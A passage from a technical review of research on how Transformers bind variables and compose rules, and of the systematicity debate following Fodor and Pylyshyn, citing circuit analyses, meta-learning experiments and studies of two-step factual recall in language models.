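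The models fail because they record a removal incompletely. The meaning of "Remove the hat from Box 0" depends on both the hat and the box, but the models use only the hat. The tag is reusable in that it works for many objects, but it does not combine the parts of the sentence as their meaning requires. With PUT, the same models do use the box, since deleting the corresponding tag at the box number makes them leave the object out. They can therefore use the combination of an object and a box to add the object but not to remove it, which is the kind of gap between related abilities that Fodor and Pylyshyn expected of neural networks.

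## Can a small Transformer learn to use variables?

The failures with REMOVE could come from the Transformer architecture or from what CodeLlama and Llama happened to learn in training. Researchers can separate the two with small Transformers. They can write a program by hand and convert it into weights to show what the architecture can do, or train a model on data they fully control to see what it learns.

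### Programs written into the weights

RASP, a programming language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in 2021, has operations that match the parts of a Transformer. Some change the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. Others select positions and average their values, as an attention head does. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs into Transformer weights. It gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream, perpendicular to all the others.

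A program that reverses "abc", for example, needs two layers. In the first, every position attends equally to all three positions and reads a flag that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere. The average is 1/3, which an MLP layer converts into the length, 3. The MLP layer then subtracts 1 and the position's own index (0, 1 or 2), which leaves 2, 1 and 0. In the second layer, each position attends to the position with that index and copies its letter, so the output is "cba". The same weights reverse any other string up to a maximum length. (Unlike in the language models discussed so far, positions here can attend to later ones.)

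Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, compiled programs made of rules, each with a condition and an action. An attention head tests the condition by matching queries with keys, and its value vectors carry out the action. The rule language can express any computable function. It also lets a program assign a new value to a variable. In an appendix, Smolensky and colleagues write the contents of one position as a matrix $O$ and represent a variable by a vector $r$ of length 1. To give the variable the new value $f$, a layer computes

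$$O' = O + r\,(f - O^\top r)^\top$$

Here $O^\top r$ is the old value, which the layer has to cancel because it can only add to the residual stream.

These networks were not trained, and they use all-or-nothing attention instead of the usual softmax. Smolensky and colleagues stress that their results concern what Transformers can compute, not what they can learn. They also trained ordinary models on the task their hand-built network solves. Each prompt shows one rearrangement of random symbols and asks for the same rearrangement of other symbols. A small GPT-style model got 99.97% of new problems right, but only 0.7% when the problems used symbols that had appeared in training only in a one-symbol copying exercise. The model had learned the task for particular symbols, unlike a compiled program, which treats all symbols the same way.

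*ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) investigated which program a Transformer learns when several would fit the training data. One task was parity, or deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. One program for this moves along the string and flips a bit at every 1, so it works for any length if there are enough layers. Another counts all the ones in a single layer and looks up whether the count is odd, so it needs a separate entry for every count. Transformers trained on strings of up to 20 digits handled some longer strings but failed when a string had more ones than any in training, as the lookup program would.

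Training favoured the lookup program, even though it needs 31 rules and the step-by-step program needs only 7. Shaw and colleagues suggest that this is because the lookup program needs fewer layers. When they trained the MLP layers on the intermediate states of the step-by-step program and compiled the other weights by hand, the model learned to handle longer strings. The architecture could therefore represent the general solution, but training on only inputs and answers did not find it.

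### Following a chain of assignments

The most detailed study of a model that did learn to use variables is by Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* They trained a Transformer with 37.8 million parameters, 12 layers and 8 heads per layer on 450,000 short programs and nothing else. Each program has 17 lines. The first 16 each assign a number or an earlier variable to a variable, and the last asks for the value of one variable. A shortened program might read:

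```
b = 8
k = 3
q = b
m = k
z = q
#z:
```

The model should output 8. To do so, it has to follow a three-step chain from z to q, from q to b, and from b to 8. The lines about k and m are distractors. Other distractors branch off from the correct chain, as "p = b" would. The researchers used equal numbers of chains with one, two, three and four steps.

With simpler data, models had solved the task without following the assignments, for example by choosing the number at the start of the longest chain. Wu and colleagues therefore made the programs more likely to extend chains that were already long, so that the model has several long chains to choose between in each program.

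Accuracy rose in two jumps:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | Answers with a digit, but hardly better than chance |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | About 56% | Mostly answers with the number on line 1 or line 2 |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, later over 99.9% | Follows the assignments |

Five more runs with different random seeds went through the same phases. The shortcut from the middle phase works fairly well because line 1 always contains a number (it has no earlier variable to refer to) and long chains tend to start near the top.

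To see how the trained model finds the answer, the researchers ran it on a second copy of each program in which only the number at the start of the right chain was different. They then patched vectors from this copy into the original run, one position and layer at a time, and checked whether the output switched to the new number. In programs whose answer is not on the first two lines, the value moves along the chain:

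| From | To | Main heads |
|---|---|---|
| "8" in "b = 8" | "b" in "q = b" | 6.5 and, less strongly, 7.7 |
| "b" in "q = b" | "q" in "z = q" | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| "q" in "z = q" | "z" in the query | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| "z" in the query | The final colon | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

Head 8.3 (head 3 in layer 8) takes part in both the second and third steps. A model that had memorised each kind of chain separately would not need to use the same head for both, so this is some evidence of a reusable operation.

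Other patches showed that the model encodes names and values separately. Wu and colleagues used a classifier on the vectors on the right-hand side of each assignment, such as the one at "8" in "b = 8", to select 10 components that predict the number and 26 that predict the variable's name. They then swapped one set at a time between two programs. The answer changed as expected in 92% of cases for the number components and 87% for the name components. The vector at "8" thus holds both the value and the label "b", which presumably lets the model retrieve the value when "b" appears later, much as an induction head finds a token by what came before it.

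To test new combinations directly, the researchers trained another model without 10% of the possible pairs of variable and number. It learned just as well and handled the missing pairs.

### The shortcut that never went away

The final model still uses the line-1 shortcut. When the answer is on line 1 and the chain has two or more steps, an early layer copies the number directly to the final colon. Patching the layer-2 vector at that colon changed the answer in over 80% of cases throughout the rest of training. The patch should have failed more often if the general mechanism had also been supplying the right number in these programs. The corresponding shortcut for line 2 mattered only early in training.

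The shortcut does no harm on programs of the usual length, because the general mechanism overrides it when the answer is elsewhere, but it reduces accuracy at other lengths. The model stayed accurate on programs of 2 to 25 lines when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when the answer was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs with fewer than 14 or more than 17 lines. The same chain of assignments can therefore be easy or hard for the model depending on where it starts, which should not matter in a program with variables. The 99.9% figure does not reflect this because all the programs in the ordinary test had the same length.

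The patching results also don't fully explain the general mechanism. In four-step chains, the researchers could trace the value only through its first move, even though the model answered these programs correctly. The value may travel by several routes at once, so no single patch changes the answer, or the model may handle long chains in another way.

The model also remained accurate on chains of up to 13 steps when the answer was not on the first two lines, which makes the second possibility more plausible. With 12 layers, it cannot move a value along 13 links at one link per layer, so it must sometimes cover more than one link in a layer or use a different method. The answers to long chains are also easier to guess. In a program with 16 assignments, a 13-step chain leaves only three other assignments, so there are few wrong numbers to choose from.

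Wu and colleagues also tested whether the model keeps a table of all variables and updates it after every line. Probes at the line breaks recovered at most 31% of the values of assigned variables, and the complete table in only 9% of cases. The researchers conclude that the model tracks only the assignments it needs. This can't be quite right, because the vectors at earlier lines cannot depend on the query, which comes last. It seems more likely that each line holds the value of its own variable and that no single vector contains them all.

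### Why the general mechanism comes late

Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, offer an explanation for the late and sudden jump. Training adjusts an attention score $s$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s} = A\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial A} - \sum_k A_k \frac{\partial L}{\partial A_k}\right)$$

where $L$ is the loss and $A$ is the attention weight that the score produces. A token that gets almost no attention therefore produces almost no signal that it deserves more. If the score of the right variable is 5 below that of a punctuation mark, the variable gets about 0.7% of the attention, and the signal shrinks by the same factor. Frequent surface patterns are easy to learn and attract attention first. The variables can catch up only once attention to these patterns weakens.

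In a small Transformer that Zhao and Du trained on artificial code, the learning signal for variable names stayed weak while the loss was high, then rose abruptly. Their theory assumes that surface patterns dominate the training signal early on, an assumption they checked in their own models. The line-1 shortcut in the assignment programs is a different kind of pattern from punctuation, so the theory may apply only partly to those programs.

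### Looking up a number, then adding it

The assignment programs require only retrieval, but the model in *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) also has to calculate with the values it retrieves. It reads sequences such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19" and has to give the sum, 36. Addition is modulo 59, and the operands can be two numbers, two variables or one of each. The model has two layers, each with one attention head, and only the second has an MLP.

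In the first layer, attention copies each variable's name to the number assigned to it, so the vector at "17" also contains "b". It also copies the two operands, "b" and "19", to the last position, an equals sign. In the second layer, the equals sign attends to the number whose stored name matches "b", and to "19". The OV circuit copies both numbers, and the MLP layer receives roughly the sum of the two copies. The MLP layer gets nearly the same vector for the same two numbers whether or not the problem uses variables.

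To confirm this, the researchers skipped the attention step and gave the MLP layer the two copies directly:

$$W_U\,\text{MLP}_2\big(OV_2(a) + OV_2(b)\big)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the embeddings of the two numbers. This part of the model alone gave the right sum for 99.94% of all pairs. Its neurons respond to cosines of the two numbers, as though the 59 numbers lay on a circle. The addition is therefore a separate module that does not depend on where its inputs came from, which is close to calling a function with a variable in programming. Adding the two copies together works here because order does not matter in addition. It would not be enough for subtraction, because the MLP layer's input would not indicate which number to subtract.

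The training data left out about 30% of the possible sums in every form. If 1 + 3 was missing, so were "c = 1, c + 3" and "c = 3, 1 + c". Some variables also never appeared in one of the two operand positions. The trained model correctly answered 99.4% of the missing sums and 99.6% of the problems with variables in new positions.

The model learned the parts one after another. In the first 5,000 steps, it learned to add plain numbers. Between steps 5,300 and 5,400, the lookup circuit formed and accuracy on sums with variables jumped. The model still failed when the variable b was the second operand, a case excluded from training, because attention from the equals sign to b was too weak there. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected this kind of gap, where a working lookup operation fails for one variable in one position. The gap closed between steps 14,500 and 16,000, although the training data still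 didn't include the missing case. In a second run, the model had trouble with a different variable.

Exoo and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why the model learns addition before lookup. They prove that, in a simplified model that can already add, the next training step changes the second attention layer mainly by making it match each variable with itself. The lookup circuit can therefore get its learning signal from an addition module that already works. However, the model and the task are very simple, and every lookup takes a single step.

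### Storing and ignoring

In both of these tasks, each variable keeps the same value throughout. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Soni, Traylor and colleagues (2026) trained small Transformers on a task where the values can change, adapted from experiments on human working memory. Each item consists of an instruction (store or ignore), one of two registers, and a symbol. The model has to decide whether the symbol matches the one the register currently holds. If the instruction is "store", the new symbol then replaces the old one. For instance, after "store K in register 0" and "store L in register 1", the correct answer to "ignore K in register 1" is "different", because register 1 holds L. It still holds L afterwards, because the instruction was "ignore".

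The models have two layers with two attention heads each and no MLP layers. The key for each stored item combines its instruction, register and symbol, and the query specifies a register. Items marked "ignore" received 0.4% of the attention, and items marked "store" received 86.8%. When the researchers patched only an item's key, changing "store" to "ignore", attention moved away from the item in every test case. When they patched the register in the query, attention moved to the item held in the other register.

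The old symbols remain available when a register receives a new one, but the model attends to the latest. When the researchers patched the key of the latest symbol in register 1 so that it belonged to register 0, the model went back to the previous symbol in register 1. Reading the latest symbol is enough to handle updates correctly, which the language models often failed to do with REMOVE.

Soni and colleagues found that the models learn this mechanism only if the training data requires it. In the main task, any symbol can go into either register. In two control tasks, each register has its own set of symbols, so the symbol alone reveals the register. The last column of the table gives accuracy on symbol-register pairs left out of training.

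| Training data | Uses "store" and "ignore" | Selects by register | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any symbol in either register | Yes | Yes | 99.7% |
| Separate symbols, "ignore" items drawn from the same sets | Yes | No | 77.2% |
| Separate symbols, with a further set for "ignore" items | No | No | 88.6% |

All three rows come from the same architecture, so attention alone does not produce registers. The main task also gave the models more symbols per register, but this does not explain the difference, because accuracy on new pairs was still 95.3% when the researchers left out many more pairs. Of the two controls, the model that learned neither part of the mechanism did better on new pairs than the one that learned half of it, and Soni and colleagues have no explanation for this.

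With three registers, accuracy levelled off at about 95%, and doubling the training time did not help. Models that had first learned the two-register task passed 95% within a few rounds of training on the three-register task, while those that had first learned a control task benefited much less. The models trained on two registers apparently carried over the use of registers, not just familiarity with the symbols.

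### What the training data must contain

A model only needs variables if the same name takes different values in different examples. If register 0 only ever holds certain symbols, the model can learn facts about those symbols instead. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea by training models on sequences in which the tokens' algebraic meanings change from one sequence to the next. The models reached almost perfect accuracy, even on algebraic structures that were not in the training data. Changing the meanings led the models to learn symbolic methods, but not a single general one. They used several specialised methods, such as copying an earlier answer and recognising the element that leaves others unchanged.

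Shortcuts also have to fail often enough during training for a model to learn a more general method. Competing chains forced the model of Wu and colleagues to follow assignments, but it kept the line-1 shortcut because the shortcut did not reduce accuracy on programs of fixed length. Training on programs of varying length would probably have weakened it. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) describes similar gaps in Transformers designed so that researchers can read what they learned as Python code. One of these programs counts seven occurrences of a symbol correctly but cannot output the answer, because seven is not among its possible outputs. Adding training examples with larger counts fixed this.

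Variety in the training data matters as well as structure. *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) proves that Transformers trained on templates will generalise to unseen symbols if the data has enough examples and no symbol is much more common than the others. Li and Webb's models likewise needed either many symbols or many rules before they relied on an abstract rule. Exoo and colleagues found that their model had to see about a quarter of all possible sums to learn addition in general, and about one example with two variables for every five without any.

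Even with suitable data, a model may not learn to use variables properly. Soni and colleagues trained 20 models on the main two-register task with different random seeds, and only 5 reached 100% accuracy. The other 15 scored between 94% and 99.99%, but many of them failed the patching tests for registers, so a model can get nearly every answer right without using variables properly.

Ordinary text contains many names whose referents change, and pretrained models learn to bind items to each other, but they seem less practised at doing this several times in a row. *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It* (2026) reports that pretrained models follow a chain of assignments in a prompt for only a short distance by default, but that a small trained change to their weights makes them follow it much further.

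## Do trained models apply rules to new structures or recombine familiar ones?

The small models in the previous section learned one operation, such as looking up a variable, and applied it to new contents. People can also learn new operations. A child who learns "twice" from "jump twice" can immediately apply it to "skip". To do the same, a model has to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to words that did not appear with it in those examples.

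### A new language in every episode

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a small Transformer to generalise systematically, using a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. Training consists of 100,000 short episodes, each with its own invented language. Some words stand for colours, and others are functions that repeat or rearrange the colours of the words around them. These rules form a grammar that the model never sees. It reads 14 worked examples and a query, and must output the query's colours. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it can learn a new language only from the examples in its input.

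A shortened episode might contain these examples:

| Words | Colours |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| lug | blue |
| zup | yellow |
| dax fep | red red red |
| lug fep | blue blue blue |
| dax kiki lug | blue red |

The query is "zup fep kiki lug". The function "fep" repeats the colour before it three times, and "kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after, so the answer is blue, yellow, yellow, yellow. No example combines "zup" with a function or "fep" with "kiki". In the next episode "zup" may be a function and "fep" a colour, so the model cannot simply store word meanings in its weights.

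On a test of this kind, 25 people gave the answer required by the grammar 80.7% of the time. The model from Lake and Baroni's best training run answered every query correctly when it chose its most probable answer. On an older benchmark, where a model sees "jump" only by itself and must then follow commands such as "jump around right twice", the method reduced the same architecture's error rate from 99.27% to 0.22%. It still failed completely on benchmark tests that required longer outputs or more complex sentence structures. Lake and Baroni wrote that they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, but also that the method should only work when a new episode resembles the training episodes.

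### A circuit that works with slots

These scores do not show how the model computes its answers. Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, traced the computation in a smaller version with two encoder layers, two decoder layers and eight attention heads per layer. This smaller model correctly answered 94% of new questions, each of which required applying only one function.

In one of their examples, A is red, B is blue, D is pink, and "B S D" gives "pink blue pink". The question is "A S B". The circuit finds the answer in three steps:

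1. **Unbind.** Each colour in "pink blue pink" attends to its own symbol in "B S D" and to the function symbol S. Comparing the two positions gives the symbol's slot. D is in the third slot and B in the first, so the pattern is third, first, third.
2. **Rebind.** Each symbol in the examples attends to its copy in the question and picks up its slot there, which is the first for A and the third for B. The colours then get these slots from their symbols, so red carries "first" and blue carries "third".
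3. **Produce.** The decoder reads the first slot in the pattern, "third", and uses it as a query. An output head attends to the colour with the matching slot, blue, and copies it. The decoder then does the same for the rest of the pattern.

The output is blue, red, blue. If $\pi(k)$ is the *k*-th slot in the pattern, $q_s$ is the symbol in slot *s* of the question, and $c$ gives a symbol's colour, then the *k*-th output is

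$$y_k = c\big(q_{\pi(k)}\big)$$

The pattern $\pi$ contains no information about particular colours, so it works for any symbols in the question. The last step resembles the lookbacks that language models use for binding, with a slot as the address.

Tang, Lake and Jazayeri tested the account by removing heads. When they kept only the two types of encoder head that find the symbol and the function symbol in the first step, the slots still reached the output head's query. Removing either type disrupted this information. They then swapped the slots of A and B in the rebinding step and left the output head's queries unchanged. As predicted, the head's attention moved from the correct colour to the other one, whereas shuffling the slots at random had no such systematic effect. The circuit is sufficient to explain the behaviour, but the swap reduced the model's accuracy only from 94% to 76% because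 other heads do similar work.

The researchers also trained probes to identify which function a question used, but the probes performed at chance. The model seems to have nothing like the function vectors in large language models. It takes the pattern directly from the worked example rather than inferring what S means and applying it.

The circuit also depends on the position of the function symbol. When the researchers wrote "S A B" instead of "A S B", accuracy fell to chance. They found a similar circuit in a model with three layers in each half, trained on functions with up to five arguments, but its questions also used only one function each. This circuit would not be enough to answer a query such as "zup fep kiki lug", because no single worked example contains the pattern for the whole answer.

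### What happens when the structure changes

Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, tested the larger model on such queries. They distinguish three levels of evidence that a model has learned to compose:

- Benchmark evidence is accuracy on new episodes of the same kind as those in training.
- Behavioural evidence comes from changing the structure of queries and rules in a controlled way and checking whether the model still applies the rules.
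- Grammar-level evidence requires recovering an explicit grammar from the model's internal computations and showing that it accounts for the model's answers.

They collected evidence at the first two levels and did not examine the model's internals.

A retrained copy of Lake and Baroni's Transformer scored 95.2% on the benchmark. But 178 of the benchmark's 200 grammars used a set of three function forms that had already occurred together in training, though with different words. About three quarters of the training queries applied at most one function. A model could therefore score well by learning to fill familiar structures with new words.

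Accuracy fell from 98.4% for queries of two tokens to 64.5% for queries of eight, even though the model had trained on all these lengths. The same decline appeared in queries that only listed several colour words, so a failure to apply rules does not fully explain it. At nine tokens, one more than the longest training queries, accuracy was 16.3%.

The Transformer failed on functions of a form it had not seen in training. In training, the output of every function referred to its arguments at least twice, as in "red red". When the functions in an episode referred to their argument only once, and so returned it unchanged, the Transformer got 0% of new queries right. In a separate test that changed only one function per episode, it usually failed to reproduce even the worked examples of such functions, although the answers were in its input.

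By contrast, the model was 95% accurate when Willkomm and colleagues combined a familiar arrangement of arguments and a familiar output pattern that had never occurred together in training, compared with 96% for familiar pairings. Accuracy was 13% to 45% across their two architectures when they moved the function word, added a third argument or had the function ignore an argument, even though the worked examples demonstrated these rules just as often. The model can thus build some new rules from familiar parts, but it cannot reliably learn a rule with an unfamiliar part.

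Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, found similar gaps in the model that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. It could learn to repeat a colour two to eight times, but not once or nine times. When they trained a new model without fourfold rules, it did not reliably learn to repeat something four times, although its training included smaller and larger numbers.

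Accuracy also depended on the choice of colour word, which would make no difference in a classical program. One query combined all three functions from the human test with a colour word that the examples showed only by itself. Accuracy was 62% when that colour was green and 16% when it was yellow.

### Both parts right, the whole wrong

Willkomm and colleagues' most telling test uses only familiar rules and lengths. One function, *f*, reverses the order of its two arguments, and another, *g*, keeps it. In the grammars for the following query, *f* applies to the results of *g*:

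dax *f* lug *g* wif *f* zup

Here *g* keeps the middle two words in order, and *f* reverses everything around them. If these words mean red, blue, green and yellow, the answer is yellow, blue, green, red. The Transformer got every query of this form wrong. In 80.5% of cases, it answered as if all three functions were *f*, which here would give yellow, green, blue, red.

The researchers then split each query into two parts: the inner expression by itself, and the outer step with the correct inner result already filled in. With the same worked examples, the model got both parts right in 98.8% of cases. It also got every query right when all three functions really were *f*, so query length cannot explain the failure. A model that Lake and Baroni had trained without deliberately including human-like errors failed in the same way.

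This is hard to explain if the model works out both rules and then applies them in turn. It does not contradict the circuit finding, though, because the two studies tested different models on different tasks.

| | Tang, Lake and Jazayeri | Willkomm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder layers | 2 + 2 | 3 + 3 |
| Training episodes | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Functions in a question | One | None, one or several |
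| Length of a function's pattern | 2 to 5 | 2 to 8 |
| Examined the model's internals | Yes | No |

The results agree where the tasks overlap. Willkomm and colleagues' model was more than 93% accurate on short queries with a single function of a familiar form, even when the pattern was long and rare in training. Both models had trouble when the function word moved. A circuit that reads one pattern from one worked example would succeed on single functions and might use the nearest familiar pattern for a chain of functions. This explanation is a guess, because nobody has traced the larger model's computation on chains.

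The third level of evidence may also be too strict for this kind of mechanism. The circuit applies the same procedure to any symbols, but the probes found no representation of the function itself. Someone looking for an explicit grammar might miss a procedure that is general within its limits.

### How much of the space must training cover?

In some tasks, a model needs to train on only a small, well-chosen share of the possible combinations. *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026) reports a success rate of 78.2% after training on 16 of 64 possible tasks, which included every pair of instruction values, compared with 78.6% after training on all 64. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found that vision models lost between 27% and 95% of their accuracy on unseen combinations when training had little variety. More varied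 combinations helped even when the amount of data stayed the same. In theory, if a model represents concepts as separate directions that add up, two combinations for each value of a concept are enough for it to generalize to the rest.

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models on sequences of functions, each of which replaced every letter with another according to a fixed random table. They used 80% of the possible sequences for training and tested the models on the rest. Models trained only on final outputs got 0% right, even with two functions, while models trained to write out each intermediate result were almost perfect.

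Models trained only on final outputs did much better with functions such as sorting letters or finding the most common one, mainly because different sequences of these functions often have the same effect. For example, sorting a word and then finding its most common letter gives the same result as finding the letter first. A test sequence can therefore be new even though the model has trained on another sequence with the same effect. When Pruthi and colleagues ensured that no test sequence had an equivalent in training, accuracy was 4%, compared with 70% when every test sequence had one.

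Models that write out the steps still need training data that covers the test cases. Accuracy fell for both kinds of model as the positions of functions in the test sequences became less like those in training. Willkomm and colleagues cite a similar dependence in a visual version of meta-learning for compositionality, where removing examples of two-step combinations from training reduced accuracy on three-step combinations from 87% to 21%.

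The difference between the robot tasks and the chains may lie in what the model has to compute. Each part of an instruction can determine a separate part of the robot's behaviour, but the second function in a chain takes the first one's result as input. If training never rewards the model for producing that result, the model can learn each whole chain as a single function.

### Does a learned circuit answer Fodor and Pylyshyn?

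Fodor and Pylyshyn argue from roughly four premises. Human thought is systematic. This is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it. A classical symbol system explains it, because its operations work on the parts of a representation. A neural network can explain it only by implementing such a system.

**Is human thought systematic?** According to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018), the philosopher Kent Johnson argued that the natural ways of stating that language is systematic are false. The people in Lake and Baroni's experiment also made many errors, often by translating every word into exactly one colour. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that a systematic ability can coexist with unsystematic performance. For example, someone who has had a bad experience with a man called Bill may stumble over a sentence about him but still have the ability to understand it. That seems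 right, so human errors alone do not refute the premise that human thought is systematic. A defender of the network could explain its errors the same way, but would then have to explain why holding out yellow rather than green distracts it so much.

Goodale and Mascarenhas give the clearest defence of the premise that systematicity needs an explanation. They imagine minds whose language has just four sentences, *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A mind could store these as a list, like Evans's speaker who had learned every sentence separately. But if every such mind has all four sentences, the list does not explain why none has only three, and no benchmark score could answer this objection.

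A circuit can partly explain systematicity. In the model that Tang, Lake and Jazayeri studied, the ability to answer "A S B" comes with the ability to answer "B S A", because the same heads match slots whatever symbols fill them. A list of answers would not link the two abilities. This link is the best reason to think that the circuit adds something that Lake and Baroni's scores could not, but it explains systematicity only for the narrow range of questions that the circuit can answer.

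**Do classical systems explain systematicity?** Critics pointed out in the 1990s that one can also program a classical machine to be unsystematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept this but say that it takes extra work, because a grammar that allows *a* only in the first position needs a restriction that a grammar treating all names alike does not. They claim that classical systems are systematic by default, which is weaker than claiming that they must be. By that standard, it would be enough for a network if training normally led to systematic solutions.

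*Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice* (Irie and Lake, 2024) makes the best case that a network can explain systematicity through learning, without being a classical system. Irie and Lake argue that ordinary training does not directly reward a network for handling new combinations, so its failures are weak evidence of what it could learn. Meta-learning provides both the reward and the practice. Ordinary text may do so too, when it introduces a new term and then uses it in new ways. On this view, what a mind has had to learn explains its systematicity, and the architecture only has to make that learning possible.

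Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) criticise Lake and Baroni in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, but they also explain what would make this answer succeed. A training method would have to produce systematic networks reliably, since a single such network would not be enough to contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn's main criticism. Meta-learning for compositionality does not meet this standard yet, because it fails on chains of familiar rules. Irie and Lake themselves expect a model to have trouble with problems very different from those it has practised.

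Their account also has to fit human development. The people in Lake and Baroni's experiment had no comparable training in artificial grammars. Irie and Lake suggest that childhood provides similar practice, and they cite evidence that pre-school children, but not infants, can combine visual functions. They know of no meta-learning model trained on the kinds and amounts of experience children have.

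Fodor and Pylyshyn could still reply that a successful network merely implements a classical system. They held that the internal states of such a network would be irrelevant to psychology. The circuit gives this reply some support, since Tang, Lake and Jazayeri compare its slots and tokens to the roles and fillers of symbolic theories, which keep the places in a structure separate from what occupies them.

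However, the reply is too strong for these models. A network that merely implemented a classical interpreter for the hidden grammar should be able to combine two steps that it can perform separately, but Willkomm and colleagues' model cannot. The internal states also matter. The smaller model's circuit assumes a fixed position for the function word, which explains why the model fails on "S A B". Describing the model as "applying the function to its arguments" would not predict that failure. Russin and colleagues leave open the possibility that networks achieve genuine compositionality by non-classical means. The circuit is a plausible small example, because it separates places from contents without storing an explicit rule.

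The remaining position is that the challenge stands because nothing guarantees systematicity. Willkomm and colleagues cite the chains as evidence. The model had practised both rules and could apply each, so they argue that training on the failed combination would only add one more familiar structure and would not teach the model to work out such combinations for itself. The argument is persuasive for the models they tested. But Goodale and Mascarenhas do not ask for a guarantee even from classical systems, and the failure of a few models does not rule out training that would make systematic solutions the normal outcome.

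The circuit therefore meets part of the challenge, because it shows that training can produce a mechanism that links related abilities without anyone building it in. It does not show that training generally tends to do so. Willkomm and colleagues propose a test of Irie and Lake's view that bears directly on this question. They suggest training on a wider range of structures to see whether the failures on chains disappear or only move to structures that the new training leaves out.

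## Do language models answer two-step questions by composing the steps?

Large language models learn many facts from text, and some questions require two of them. To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a person would probably think of Texas first and then of its capital. A model could do the same, forming something like "Texas" in its vectors and then looking up that state's capital. Or it could map the question directly to "Austin", perhaps because texts about Dallas often mention Austin.

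If $f$ gives the state that contains a city and $g$ gives the capital of a state, the correct answer for a city $x$ is $g(f(x))$. On the first hypothesis, the model computes $z = f(x)$ and then $g(z)$. On the second, the model has learned a single function from cities to capitals, which it applies to $x$ without computing $z$.

The difference matters most when the number of possible questions is large. Suppose a model can answer four questions about the state each of 1,000 American cities is in: its capital, motto, flower and number of counties. If the model composes the steps, it needs 1,000 facts about cities and 200 about states. If it stores every answer separately, it needs 4,000 facts, and if Texas moved its capital to Houston, the model would have to relearn the answer for every Texan city.

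### Finding Texas inside a model

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for the intermediate step in Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Because superposition makes single neurons hard to interpret, they built a replacement model that uses 30 million sparse features in place of the MLP neurons. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which lets each feature write to several later layers.

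The replacement model does not reproduce the original perfectly, so for each prompt the researchers add error terms that make up the difference. They also fix the attention weights at their values in the original model. They can then calculate how strongly each feature drives each later one. These calculations produce an attribution graph, a map of the features that led to the answer and the connections between them. The researchers remove the weak connections and manually group features with similar meanings.

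In the graph for the Dallas question, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group of features that makes the model more likely to name a capital. Both routes lead to features that favour "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut alongside the two-step path, so in this case both hypotheses are partly right.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

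They then replaced the features for Texas with those for California, taken from the same question asked about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had relied only on a link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state should not have produced California's capital. The swap also suggests that the second step is reusable, since it worked on a state not mentioned in the question. When the inserted features stood for a place that isn't a US state, the researchers sometimes had to strengthen them to change the answer, so the second step may work better for states than for other places.

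Some of these results are less informative because the researchers held the activity of earlier layers at chosen values while making a change, which guarantees that some direct effects within those layers will match the graph. For this reason, they consider effects on the model's answer the best evidence. But they also suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their normal values, which may put the model in a state it never reaches on its own.

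The method leaves out much of the computation. It holds the attention weights fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why the model moved information about Texas from one position to another. The graph also contains error terms that nobody can interpret. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small part of the mechanism. The Dallas example shows that a large model can compose two facts, but it provides little evidence about how often models do so.

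### When the second step comes too late

In an earlier study, *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Biran, Gottesman and colleagues looked at many more questions in less detail. They built a set of 82,020 two-step questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to get from the song to John Lennon, whom the paper calls the bridge entity, and then from Lennon to Yoko Ono.

To remove shortcuts, the researchers also gave each model the question once without the song and once without the relation. They dropped the question for any model that still answered correctly, for example by completing "The spouse of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono". They then compared the questions that each model answered correctly with those it got wrong despite knowing both facts.

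To read a vector, they inserted it into a second prompt, in which the model had to describe an unnamed entity, and checked the description. In six models with 6.9 to 70 billion parameters, they recovered the bridge entity from the last token of the song's title in 41% to 78% of cases. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first appeared around layer 8 when the model answered correctly. The final answer first appeared around layer 17, at the end of the question. Between those layers, attention heads carried information from the title to the last position.

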